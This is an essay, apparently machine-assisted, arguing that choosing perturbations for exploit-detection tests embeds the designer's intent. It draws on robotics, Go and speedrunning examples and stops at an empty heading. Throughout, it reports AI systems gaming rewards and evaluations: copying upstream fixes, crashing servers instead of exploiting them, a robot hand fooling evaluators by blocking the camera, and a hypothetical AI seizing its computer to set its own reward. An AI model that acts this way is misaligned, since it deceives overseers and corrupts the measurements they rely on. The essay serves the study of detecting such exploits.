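# How the choice of perturbations builds the designer's intent into tests for AI exploits

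## Exploits, legitimate strategies and the idea of an invariance test

An invariance test for AI exploits is a way to find out whether an AI system solved a task or exploited a flaw in how its designers set it up. The tester starts from a behaviour that earned a high score, changes details of the setting that should make no difference, and sees whether the behaviour still succeeds. For example, if a computer program passes the five checks its author could see but fails five new ones of the same kind, it probably contains the five expected answers and little else. The test is attractive partly because it seems to require no account of what the designers wanted, but whether it does depends on how the tester chooses the changes.

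The need for such tests comes largely from training by reward. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn more of it. Designers cannot show the agent the outcome they have in mind, so they write a rule for computing the reward, build an environment for the agent to act in and, with language models, add written instructions. Together these make up the task specification, meaning everything used to tell the system what to do. This broad use of the term follows *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind that includes the choice of training environment in the specification along with the reward. Designer intent is the outcome the task's author wanted, which the specification may fail to capture.

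A system can therefore score well under the specification through a legitimate strategy, which achieves the intended outcome even if the method is surprising, or through an exploit, which does not achieve it. A student who gets full marks for homework by copying it is using an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues, who had collected around 60 examples by 2020, call this specification gaming. Other researchers call it reward hacking, and people who run evaluations tend to call it cheating.

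### Two surprising solutions

In one of the DeepMind examples, a stacking task from 2017, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. That face is one block's height above the table when the red block is stacked, but also when it lies upside down beside the blue one. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block over. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a fuller rule would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily overlook these conditions until they see the agent flip the block.

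Their contrasting case is the 37th move of the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played against the professional Lee Sedol in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, reproduces the recollection of David Silver, who was with the DeepMind team in Seoul. The move was a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board, and Go players learn to make shoulder hits only on the third or fourth. Players were so shocked that they suspected the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and human players now regard the move as reasonable.

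Nobody calls Move 37 an exploit, although AlphaGo and the block-stacking agent both searched for whatever raised their scores and found something their makers had not foreseen. The difference is that DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win at Go and scored it on wins, whereas the designers of the block-stacking task wanted a stack but scored the height of a block's face. Krakovna and colleagues draw the same distinction. They argue that an agent's creativity yields a desirable novel solution when the specification is correct and can yield gaming when it is incorrect. They concede that such solutions lie on a spectrum, with no "objective way to distinguish between them". The spectrum runs from low to high correctness of the specification, and a specification is correct only relative to what somebody wanted.

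Two simulated robots show how little a movement alone tells us about whether it is an exploit. The developer of one wanted it to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which Krakovna and colleagues class as the exploitation of a simulator bug. The other belonged to a team looking for as many different gaits as possible. The team removed the rule that ended a trial whenever the robot's torso dropped too low, to see what would happen. The robot fell over at once and pushed itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly ever touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues also class this as an exploit, though for a team collecting unusual gaits it was at least arguably a discovery.

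People can also reach different verdicts on the same experiment. Researchers often use Atari games to compare learning algorithms, and Krakovna and colleagues observe that for this purpose it is unimportant whether an agent wins through a loophole. They even call specification gaming "a good sign" in this context, since the agent has found a new way to reach the objective it was set. But someone who needs the Lego blocks stacked will see the arm's flip as a failure.

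### How current definitions refer to intent

Six years later, the definitions still depend on what somebody intended. Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, describe reward hacking as the discovery of an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward". They sort their collected cases by whether the reward was flawed or the environment too loosely constrained, and they call the boundary between the two fuzzy. In one case, agents learning to play StarCraft II found that if they left the area that the training software controlled, the game's built-in AI took over and fought competently for them. The researchers fixed the edge of the area, so the collection lists the flaw as environmental. If they had penalised the agents for leaving instead, it would have listed the same behaviour under flawed rewards. An inspector therefore cannot find exploits simply by looking for the broken part, because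 which part counts as broken depends partly on which one the designers choose to fix.

The definition is much the same for programming tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of language models that repair software, defines reward hacking as earning high reward without completing the intended task. The model receives a description of a problem and a copy of the software project from before its maintainers fixed it, and hidden tests then score the model's repair. A carelessly prepared copy still contains the project's later history, so the model can look up the maintainers' fix instead of working one out. The tests pass either way, so the reward doesn't distinguish the two, and training reinforces the lookup just as it would a real repair.

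Loopholes also matter to organisations that evaluate finished models, because they spoil the measurements. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards institute, Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task "is intended to measure" and its implementation, in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement. They distinguish solution contamination, in which a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. On one internal benchmark, models had to attack a server through a particular known vulnerability, but some crashed it with a generic denial-of-service attack instead, and the grader accepted this. At least 4.8 percent of the logs on that benchmark contained a success that came from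 cheating.

On a background page to that post, published in November 2025, NIST says that the evaluator's intent is what counts. In its view, a solution can be cheating even if it breaks no explicit rule, and whether or not the model understood, or should have understood, that it was out of bounds. NIST is concerned with external validity, meaning whether a result carries over to the world outside the study. For example, crashing a server does not show that a model can exploit a specific vulnerability in one.

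The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies more heavily on written rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or explicitly disallowed, and that reaches a goal by a shortcut or other unintended solution which the task "was not meant to, or should not, permit". Each of AISI's cybersecurity tasks has a defined scope and a set of rules, so a reviewer can check many cases against a document without guessing what the designer wanted. But the rules exist to mark out the intended solution, and they cover only what their author foresaw. Krakovna and colleagues write that the false assumptions agents exploit are more often "details that simply never occurred to the designer".

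None of this is peculiar to AI. Hill, in *Gaming the System*, an essay by a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, models the matter with a club that assesses applications for membership. The club has rules R, and the rules determine a set M of successful applications. The club's founders also have in mind a set G, the kind of members they want. Someone games the system by constructing an application X that satisfies the rules and thwarts the intention:

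X ∈ M but X ∉ G.

In these terms, an exploit is in M but not in G, while a legitimate strategy is in both. Hill's definition of gaming explicitly excludes innocent but unanticipated ways of getting a result. She also suggests, as a worrying hypothesis rather than a theorem, that however R is refined, M will always include some unwanted applications and exclude some welcome ones. Anyone can compute M by applying the rules, but sorting its members into exploits and legitimate strategies seems to require G, a "vaguely-defined result" that only the founders can supply.

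### Changing what should not matter

The invariance test is meant to make G unnecessary. Suppose a teacher sets twenty multiple-choice questions with four options each, and a pupil who has memorised the string of letters on the answer sheet scores twenty. The suspicious teacher sets the same questions again in a different order. A pupil who knows the subject does about as well as before, but the memoriser writes down the old letters and, if the correct letters are evenly spread, can expect about five right answers, the same as from guessing. The teacher can tell the two apart without having to define what it means to understand the subject or know how either pupil reached the answers.

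The nominal environment is the unchanged setting in which the behaviour first succeeded, which in this case is the first sitting. A perturbation is a deliberate change to one or more details of that environment, its inputs, or the output that the grader scores. Each new order of the questions is a perturbation. The perturbation family is the set of perturbations the test allows, with their ranges and weights. The teacher's perturbation family might contain every order of the twenty questions, all equally likely. It might also contain some less frequently used papers in which the numbers in the sums vary within some range.

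The pass mark is the share of perturbations under which the behaviour must still succeed, which is separate from the mark needed on any single paper. If sixteen right answers count as success at one sitting, the teacher might require success in nine out of ten orderings. Requiring all ten would wrongly flag an able pupil who had one bad day. In an invariance test, then, loss of success under a family of perturbations counts as evidence of an exploit.

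There is some reason to expect exploits to be detectable like this, because many of them depend on a peculiarity of the place where the agent found them. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play Doom entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The agent learned to move so that the imitation monsters never fired, or so that their fireballs went out as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a policy looks good in the imitation but fails in the actual game, where fireballs do not behave like that. In another of the collected cases, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own steady rhythm. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. If someone had switched those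 computers off, the score would presumably have collapsed, whereas a true oscillator would have kept working.

Researchers already use simple versions of the test on language models. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, compares a program's results on test cases the model could see with its results on held-out cases, because a hack should pass the visible cases and fail the others. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) renames the objects in logic puzzles and checks whether the model's answer still holds. The programming results show that such evidence can mislead in both directions. Some honest solutions failed the held-out cases only because they were not good enough, which makes them false positives. Hacks can also pass every test, and *EvilGenie* warns that a study meant to catch every instance of reward hacking cannot begin by setting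 aside the solutions that pass all the tests.

A further difficulty is that someone has to decide, before testing begins, which details should not matter and by what standard. If the Lego arm were given a green block instead of the red one, or a different table, the flip would earn just as much reward, so an agent that flips the block would pass a test made up only of such changes. A grader that measured the height of the block's top face would expose the flip, because a flipped block's top face is on the table, while a stacked block's is two blocks up. The teacher made a similar choice. Shuffling the questions seemed fair, but translating them into a language the pupils couldn't read would have failed the able pupil as well as the memoriser.

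## The argument that the perturbation family decides the verdict

A teacher who shuffles the questions and a teacher who translates them disagree about what the paper was supposed to examine. The same disagreement can arise over any invariance test, and it leads to an argument that such a test cannot do without the designer's intent:

1. Whether a behaviour passes an invariance test depends on the perturbation family.
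2. A fair family leaves out changes that alter the task.
3. Which changes alter the task depends on what the task is.
4. The literal specification cannot say what the task is, because the exploit satisfies it.
5. So the designer's intent has to say what the task is.

The conclusion is that whoever chooses the perturbation family thereby specifies the designer's intent. The claim most open to dispute is that only intent could determine what the task is.

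### Why a mixed record can pass or fail

The first premise has a short proof. Let U be the set of all variants of the nominal environment that a tester might use. Suppose a behaviour succeeds in at least one of them, s, and fails in at least one other, f. A tester who uses only s gives the behaviour 100%, and a tester who uses only f gives it zero. A tester who uses both, with weight w on s and the rest on f, gives it

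score = w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w,

which can be any number between zero and one. So whatever the pass mark, one family passes the behaviour and another fails it. Nobody would run a serious test on one or two variants, but larger families do the same if the tester draws them mostly from the variants where the behaviour succeeds, or mostly from the others. The only behaviours that escape are those that succeed everywhere in U or nowhere.

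In an invented example, a designer wants a robot that crosses a simulated floor, and scores it on reaching the far side. One robot slides across and another walks. The slider succeeds when the coefficient of friction, which is higher for floors with more grip, is 0.45 or below. The walker's feet slip on smoother floors, so it succeeds only at 0.35 or above. Both succeed at the nominal value of 0.4. The pass mark is 80%, and the tester draws the friction uniformly from a range that either contains the nominal value or lies next to it.

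| Range of friction | Slider's score | Walker's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38–0.42 | 100% | 100% | both pass |
| 0.2–0.6 | 62.5% | 62.5% | both fail |
| 0.4–0.8 | 12.5% | 100% | only the walker passes |
| 0.1–0.4 | 100% | about 17% | only the slider passes |

The range from 0.2 to 0.6 is 0.4 wide. The slider succeeds from 0.2 to 0.45, which is 0.25 wide, so it scores 0.25/0.4, or 62.5%. The walker succeeds from 0.35 to 0.6, which is also 0.25 wide, so it gets the same score.

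All four ranges contain the nominal value, and none is absurd. The range from 0.4 to 0.8 might represent dry floors, and the range from 0.1 to 0.4 wet or polished ones. A tester who already thinks of sliding as cheating would naturally choose the dry range, but someone who needs a machine for a wet factory floor would choose the other and reject the walker.

The weights matter as much as the range. Suppose the tester keeps the range from 0.2 to 0.6 but takes 60% of the trials from above 0.45, 25% from the stretch where both robots succeed, and 15% from below 0.35. The walker then scores 85% and the slider 40%. If the tester swaps the 60% and the 15%, the robots swap scores. The pass mark matters too, since both robots fail the uniform test at 80% but would pass it at 60%. The width of the range still decides the verdict when the range extends equally far on either side of the nominal value,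 even though that choice looks impartial. In this example, the two robots then always get the same score. With a pass mark of 80%, both pass if the range extends no more than about 0.083 each way, and both fail if it extends further.

Tests of robot-control models show a similar dependence, although they measure robustness and do not look for exploits. *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots that move around while handling objects, compares twelve control policies under mild, medium and strong changes of scene, lighting and camera. The policy that does best under mild changes may not keep its lead under stronger ones. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tests six models under six kinds of change, including changes to the camera's viewpoint, the robot, the lighting and the layout of objects. OpenPI has the best average of the six models, 85.31%, although several others beat it on the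 unchanged tasks. Under camera changes, it scores 70.63%. With the 80% pass mark from the invented example, OpenPI would therefore pass a test that averaged its scores over all six kinds of change but fail one that used only camera changes.

The choice of family may reorder real systems less than the proof allows. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tests fourteen robot policies on eight kinds of event during a task, and the policies tend to struggle with the same events. The average rank correlation between two policies' losses is 0.80, where 1 would mean that the events ranked in the same order of difficulty for both. This suggests that a harsher family often lowers all the policies' scores together. But it still changes which policies pass. Changes of appearance and clutter lowered the policies' success rates by 1.2 to 16.2 percentage points, and changes of geometry lowered them by 21.2 to 52.4. Moving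 the target object or its container did the most damage to eleven of the policies, but one exception, Fast-WAM, suffered most from sensor noise, which cut its success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%.

### When no family can reverse a ranking

The choice of perturbation family cannot reverse every ranking. Behaviour A dominates behaviour B if A succeeds in every variant where B succeeds, and in some further variants too. Under any weights, A's score then equals B's score plus the weight on the further variants, which cannot be negative. So no family ranks A below B, and A passes every test that B passes.

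A third invented robot, a crawler, crosses at any friction from 0.1 to 0.8, so it dominates both the slider and the walker if the tester considers only that range. Neither the slider nor the walker dominates the other, because only the slider succeeds at 0.3 and only the walker succeeds at 0.5. Dominance therefore gives a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of behaviours but not others. Once the variants and the meaning of success are fixed, anyone can work out this ordering without knowing which floors the designer cared about.

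This is useful, but it isn't a test for exploits. Building a better robot doesn't make the walker any more of an exploit. The ordering also depends on the criterion of success. Krakovna and colleagues raise the extreme case of a very advanced AI system that might take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward to a high value. If success means a high recorded reward, a system that can do this in every variant dominates every honest system that sometimes fails. But the same system may not succeed in any variant if success means that the robot reaches the far side of the floor. Somebody has to choose the criterion, and the obvious reason to prefer the robot's position is that the designer wanted the robot to cross the floor.

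The ordering also depends on which variants the tester includes. If the tester adds a floor with a friction of 0.05, on which the slider still succeeds and the crawler does not, the crawler no longer dominates the slider. Adding more variants can never restore that dominance, because the one where the crawler failed and the slider succeeded remains in the set.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that every policy is Pareto optimal when the set of environments includes every one that a computer program could generate. A policy, meaning a complete rule for choosing actions, is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality therefore can't rank policies over this set. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains the proof. For any given policy, one can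 construct "buddy environments" that reward it and punish the others, so no other policy does at least as well in every environment. A tester can reasonably object that an environment designed to punish every policy except one sets a different task, but making that objection requires already having a view of what the task is.

Weighting the enormous universe by a seemingly neutral principle, such as simplicity, still leaves the tester with a choice to make. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence of roughly this kind, which adds up an agent's rewards across all computable environments and gives more weight to those that short programs can generate. But the length of a program depends on the machine it is written for. Leike and Hutter prove that, with a suitable choice of reference machine, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum,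 while an agent that is optimal under the original choice can score close to the minimum. Their construction puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from a favoured policy, and then gives it no reward from then on. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". A practical tester would never use the contrived reference machines in these proofs, but would again need a reason for ruling them out.

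### What has to be known about the task

A fair family excludes changes that alter the task because failure at a different task is poor evidence about the original one. If a tester reversed the aim of Go so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo would presumably play terribly, but nobody would infer that Move 37 had been an exploit. The robot researchers work on the same assumption, and *IndustrialVLA-Bench* describes its changes as leaving the "underlying task semantics" as they were.

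The second premise is slightly too strict, because changes to the task can also be informative. In *LIBERO-MAX*, some events move the object that the robot has to reach, and a robot that tracks the object should change its path. Similarly, a teacher who changes the numbers in a sum learns something if the pupil writes the old answer, but the teacher has to know the new answer to mark it. A tester can use any change if she knows what would count as success after it, but to know that, she has to understand the task at least as well as she would to exclude the change.

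Testers do not always need to know much about the intended task to choose a fair perturbation. The computers near Bird and Layzell's circuit are not part of the oscillator on almost any understanding of the task, so people who disagreed about the details would still have agreed that switching the computers off was a fair test. It is harder to decide which changes in friction are fair. A coefficient of 0.7 is an ordinary condition for a robot meant for dry floors, but it changes the task for a robot meant for an ice rink. The third premise is therefore true, but it causes trouble only where a change is fair under some plausible versions of the task and unfair under others.

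The fourth premise needs more revision. It fits the boat-racing game Coast Runners, another example from Krakovna and colleagues. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly and also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. If the task is simply to collect the specified reward, the agent did it well and there is no exploit to detect.

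However, the specification also includes any written instructions, and many exploits break those, such as attacks outside the scope that the UK's AI Security Institute sets for its cybersecurity tasks. The designer of the floor-crossing task could likewise have written that the robot must cope with friction from 0.4 to 0.8. The slider would then fail the literal specification, and a tester could take the perturbation family directly from the text. But the literal specification cannot separate two behaviours that both satisfy all of it. And to write the range down in advance, the designer has to decide which floors matter, a decision the tester would otherwise have faced.

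### Speedrunning and public rules

The argument for using the designer's intent is that the literal specification cannot settle what the task is. But a community's published rules or shared customs might settle it instead, and philosophers of sport have argued about this for games. Ricksand's *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* applies three of their positions to video games. Formalists hold that the formal rules define a game entirely. Conventionalists add the customs that players share, and interpretivists look for the principles behind the rules, including the skills that the game is supposed to test. Formalism has the same difficulty as the idea that a task is whatever its literal specification rewards. If a video game's code is its rulebook, then whatever the code allows is legal, and formalists cannot object to glitches or cheat codes.

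Ricksand writes about speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. Runners save a lot of time by using glitches, such as walking through a wall that the programmers thought was solid. Each game's community divides runs into categories with separate leaderboards. An "Any%" run only has to reach the end, a "100%" run usually also has to collect every optional item, and a "glitchless" run cannot use certain techniques. The *Leaderboard Rules* of ZeldaSpeedRuns, a site for Nintendo's Zelda games, allow glitches in almost all cases unless a category bans them. Going through a wall in *Ocarina of Time* may therefore help a runner set a record in one category but would void a run in the glitchless one, even though the code and Nintendo's intentions are the same in both cases.

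Speedrunning looks like a counterexample to the claim that the designer's intent must define the task. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, argues that speedrunners have made their own game out of the software, so they have no reason to treat the programmers' intentions as binding, and that for them the code is like the laws of physics. He compares a glitch to the Fosbury Flop, a high-jump technique that used ordinary physics in a way other jumpers hadn't thought of and broke no rule of the sport.

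The programmers' intentions would also make a poor rule for runners. The blogger apriiori (2025), in *you can't just ban all "unintended game behavior"*, discusses cases from Minecraft. One bug makes an empty bucket look full of water. This only slows runners down, so disqualifying them for it would be silly. Another bug makes the character eat two items of food at once, which usually helps a runner but often happens by accident. Runners are also allowed to earn an achievement for a long rail journey by letting minecarts push one another along a flat roof without rails. The developers plainly didn't intend this, and apriiori suspects that the community permits it because no one wants to build a kilometre of track.

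Public rules can even determine what counts as success. GamesRadar's *Legend of Zelda*, a news article, describes a 17-minute run of another Zelda game, *The Wind Waker*, when the record was almost 44 minutes. The runner used a glitch to make the game execute his own instructions and jump to the closing credits. *Ocarina of Time* runners accept such a jump as finishing the game. The *Wind Waker* community's rules did not allow the run at the time, and members were debating whether to allow it.

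So a tester can take both the criterion of success and the permitted methods from public rules, without consulting the people who made the software. But although Nintendo made *Ocarina of Time*, the runners set the task of finishing it within certain limits, so the relevant designer intent is the runners', and their rules reflect their purposes. Hemmingsen observes that "glitchless" categories exclude only selected glitches, usually to preserve the challenges that runners enjoy. After a glitch in *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* cut the Any% record from around 53 minutes to 12, the community let the record stand and opened a new category without the glitch.

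The runners' purposes become visible when the rules don't settle a case. According to ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Ocarina of Time*, an older version of the game's leaderboard, players voted on the glitchless rules because it was so unclear what counted as a glitch. They allowed Link, the player's character, to attack through a wall but not to walk through one. They added that a questionable technique missing from the list of permitted ones is "probably banned". Kotaku reported on a later discovery, the Gate Skip, in which a bomb blast and a well-timed leap carry the young Link over a large gate and save four to five minutes. The trick used no unintended mechanics, but it changed the run so much that many runners thought it as drastic as a glitch. One leading runner, Makai, explained that the Japanese community judged glitches by both technique and result, while Western players looked only at technique.

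Community leaders circulated two possible definitions of being out of bounds. The first was "anywhere Link was never intended to be at any point in the game", and the second was "areas beyond the normal confines of the map". A referee could apply the second by looking at the map, but the first requires judging what Nintendo's designers intended. Runners favoured one or the other depending on whether they wanted the category to reward fast movement or large skips.

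Scholars have not found a definition that would spare the players this choice. Scully-Blaker, in *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, separates the implicit rules that players generally assume from the explicit rules in the code, which a speedrun can never break. Ricksand objects that nobody knows what an average player assumes about a fantasy world, and that one dungeon in *Ocarina of Time* is full of solid-looking walls that the player has to walk through. He would allow any mechanic that doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. Link may use a bomb blast to jump further, for example, because blasts throw people in that world. Hemmingsen, by contrast, thinks the programmers' intentions matter to runners because runners prefer to go against them. In *Sonic the Hedgehog*, runners may use a glitch to skip from near the start of some levels to the end, but may not enter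 the secret code that selects a level, although both avoid playing the level. He thinks this is because the programmers put the code there for that purpose, whereas the glitch subverts their plans. If he is right, a referee does need to know something about the programmers' intentions, but only because the runners have made their rules depend on them.

Convention also has a weakness that matters more outside games. Ricksand points out that if agreement is the only source of the rules, the same run can be a world record or invalid depending on its date. Runners can live with this because a dissatisfied group can open another leaderboard. But if a committee votes that a robot only has to work on dry floors, that doesn't help someone who needs one for wet floors.

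### Private intention and declared purpose

The speedrunning case shows the difference between a private intention and a declared purpose, which are both often called "intent". A private intention is whatever the task's author had in mind, which other people can learn only by asking or guessing. A declared purpose is a public statement, made before the test, of what the task is for, in terms other people can apply. Both come from somebody's wishes, but a test that depends on a declared purpose is much easier to check.

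Suppose the designer of the floor-crossing task announces beforehand that the robot is for floors with friction between 0.4 and 0.8, all equally common. A tester can then construct the perturbation family without consulting her and find that the walker scores 100% and the slider 12.5%. If she preferred the slider, she could not now claim that she had meant wet floors all along, whereas nobody could have contradicted that claim if she had never stated her purpose.

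The tester reaches the same verdict even if the designer's declaration is imprecise. If the designer says only that the floors start at 0.4 and go up to a limit somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8, the slider scores at most 50% and the walker scores 100% for any limit in that interval.

When nobody has stated a purpose, people can sometimes infer one from public evidence. Ricksand prefers to ask what a hypothetical designer could have meant, judging by the game itself, because the actual designers might have left some glitches in deliberately, and players would then have to investigate the history of each one. Similarly, anyone who knows what a boat race is can tell that the Coast Runners boat was not racing, without interviewing the people who wrote its reward. That judgment relies on custom, and there is no comparable custom for how slippery a simulated floor should be.

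A declared purpose can still omit something its author cared about. A robot might cross every floor in the announced range by gouging tracks in the surface, and the designer would be right to feel cheated. Her announcement would then be one more specification that a behaviour can satisfy without giving her what she wanted, and a tester would have to look beyond it to catch the gouging. The players try to cover such cases by warning that an unlisted technique is "probably banned", which works only because somebody with a sense of the category's purpose is there to apply the warning.

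The fifth premise is therefore too strong. Something other than the requirements the exploit already satisfies has to define the task, but it may be a custom or a published rule rather than the designer's private intention. The conclusion is also too strong, because the range from 0.4 to 0.8 commits the tester to a view about where the robot should work but not about whether it should walk. A hopping robot that crossed all those floors would pass too. A designer who wanted legs and a designer who wanted only to get a parcel across could use the same family and get the same scores. They would disagree only about a robot that crossed without legs, such as one on wheels.

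## Which details are incidental: friction, rendering, timing and test inputs

A designer who has said what a robot is for must still decide which details of its surroundings a tester may change. Suppose the robot has to stack a red block on a blue one. The colour of the wall is an incidental detail, because it can change while the task stays the same. Which block goes on top is an essential detail, because putting the blue block on the red one is a different task. Gravity is a background condition, meaning that no solution would work without it, and a working computer is another. Without gravity, the blocks would drift away however well the robot placed them.

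A failure is evidence of an exploit only if exploits fail more often than legitimate strategies do. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an exploit after a failure = odds before × P(failure | exploit) / P(failure | legitimate strategy).

If exploits fail 90% of the time under some change and legitimate strategies fail 10% of the time, one failure makes the odds that a strategy is an exploit nine times higher. If the tester cuts the power, both kinds of strategy fail every time, so a failure doesn't change the odds.

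Success without a background condition is suspicious, because a behaviour that still scores when the task is impossible is probably not doing the task. Many robots now take a written instruction along with their camera images. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such robots, includes a test that removes the instruction. Failing this test is not suspicious, since the robot could not know what anyone wanted. A robot that succeeds either guessed the task from the scene or never used the instruction. The second explanation is plausible, because *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the models it tested hardly reacted to reworded instructions, and further experiments suggested that they tended to ignore the instructions completely.

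To recognise a background condition, a tester has to know about solutions other than the one being tested. Bird and Layzell's evolved circuit needed both electricity and the nearby computers, but only electricity is a background condition, because every oscillator needs it.

There is a partly automatic way to check. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted a program to generate difficult training environments for an agent. A program that simply minimises the agent's reward tends to build impossible ones, such as mazes whose goal nobody can reach. They therefore trained a second agent and scored the program on the difference between the two:

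score = second agent's reward − first agent's reward.

In an impossible maze, both agents fail and the program scores zero. A tester could likewise ignore any variant in which no available solver succeeds. The tester would need to know the criterion of success, but nothing else about what the designer wanted.

A variant that defeats every available solver may be merely hard, and a solver that succeeds may be using an exploit of its own. The comparison between the two agents also has to be fair. Dharna and colleagues describe an attempt to use Dennis and colleagues' method on a simulated robot, in which the program could change the forces on the robot during a trial. The program seemed to distinguish the two agents and apply stronger forces to the first, so the difference in their rewards was little evidence of what was possible. The developer also still chooses which features of the environment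 can vary, such as the positions of the obstacles.

Whether a detail is incidental can also depend on its value. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier robot benchmark, varies the size of the objects that a robot handles. When the task is to put a basketball through a hoop, the benchmark scales the ball by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25, but in a hockey task the factor stays between 0.95 and 1.05. Making the basketball slightly larger is an incidental change, but making it wider than the hoop would defeat every solution. It therefore makes more sense to classify each change to a detail than to classify the detail itself.

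### Friction and the sliding robot

In Code Bullet's *AI Learns to Walk* (2019), a robot hooked its legs together and slid. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this behaviour to incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. A tester might raise the friction between the robot's body and the ground. If the slide depended on unrealistically low friction, the robot would stop, while a walking robot would keep going. The developer wanted a robot that walked, and the exact amount of friction was incidental, so the failure would be good evidence of an exploit.

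Now suppose an engineer wants a machine to cross a frozen lake and has made the simulated ground slippery on purpose. The same robot hooks its legs together and slides across. If a tester raises the friction by the same amount, the robot stops at the same place. But the stop shows only that a machine for crossing ice does not work on dry concrete. Low friction is essential to this engineer's task, and sliding may well be the best way to cross a lake where feet slip.

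Pumacay and colleagues also vary friction, and they justify their changes with a statistical assumption. Let x be what the robot observes and y the action it should take. They let the distribution of x change between training and testing, but assume that p(y | x), the probability of each action given an observation, stays the same because "the underlying task does not change". This assumption fits a change in the table's colour. It fits a change in an object's mass less well, since two bottles can look identical and need different amounts of force. As they note, the gripper then has to adapt. Unless the robot's observations include the weight, the right action for the same observation has changed, and so has p(y | x). The goal of putting the bottle in the rack has stayed the same, but it does not appear in the formula.

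Their friction coefficients run from 0.75 to 1.0, and they vary friction only in tasks that involve sliding an object. That may be a sensible range for moving things on a table, but it includes nothing as slippery as ice, so the lake engineer could not learn much from it.

Some physical settings that seem incidental specify part of the task. Simulated walking trials, for example, often end when the robot falls over, which saves computing time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted agents to learn a task only from people's judgments of their behaviour. They found that such endings "encode information about the task" even when the agent cannot observe the reward, because the agent can learn from them that falling is bad. They therefore replaced the endings with a penalty for falling. If a developer wants upright walking, such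 a cutoff may be the only part of the specification that requires it. A team collecting unusual gaits could remove the cutoff without changing its goal.

### Camera angles and colours

In Christiano and colleagues' method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chooses the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the network's predictions as its reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. According to Dharna and colleagues, the people judging the clips saw the scene from a single viewpoint.

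A tester could expose this by replaying the recorded movement from another angle. The gap between the hand and the object would be visible, whereas a real grasp would still look like one. The researchers' own remedy also changed the rendering, by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

A film-maker might want exactly the same movement and the same picture. The task could be to compose a shot in which a hand seems to hold a distant ball, like a tourist's photograph of someone holding up the Leaning Tower of Pisa. If the tester moves the camera, the illusion disappears, as it would for any shot composed this way. But the cinema audience will never see the other angle, so the camera's position is an essential part of the task.

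Moving a camera that only the evaluators use, as when replaying a recording from a new angle, does not affect what the robot does, but moving the robot's own camera changes its inputs. The robot may then fail simply because it learned to see from one position. Fei and colleagues found that modest changes, including to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position, reduced success from 95% to below 30%. Such a large fall is weak evidence of an exploit, even though most people would call the camera's position incidental to moving an object. If honest but inflexible robots also fail most of the time, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to one.

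Colour seems incidental unless the instruction mentions it. *RoboPRO* (2026), another robot benchmark, includes changes to objects that keep the goal and layout fixed, so that "only geometry and appearance change". This is reasonable if the robot has to pick up the bread, since a darker loaf is still bread. But if the instruction is to put the red block on the blue one and the tester paints the red block green, there is no longer a red block to move. The tester has then removed a background condition, unless she also edits the instruction.

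Swapping the two colours is worse. A robot that follows the instruction will now pick up the block that used to be blue. If the grader identifies the blocks by their internal labels in the simulator and still requires the original block on top, it will mark this as a failure, and the test will flag a robot that did what it was told. A robot that has memorised the movement and ignores colour will pass.

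The problem also arises outside toy examples, because robot tasks often name things by colour. *CofactVLA* (2026), a study of how to make robots depend less on misleading cues, uses instructions such as putting the apple on the yellow plate. Its changes include adding objects that resemble the red apple in kind or colour, which makes the apple harder to pick out but leaves the instruction with one right answer. Repainting the yellow plate would remove that answer. In one test, Morgan and colleagues go further and replace the instruction with one from a different task. A robot that keeps doing the original task has ignored the new instruction, so the tester should count this as a failure.

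### Timing and sticky actions

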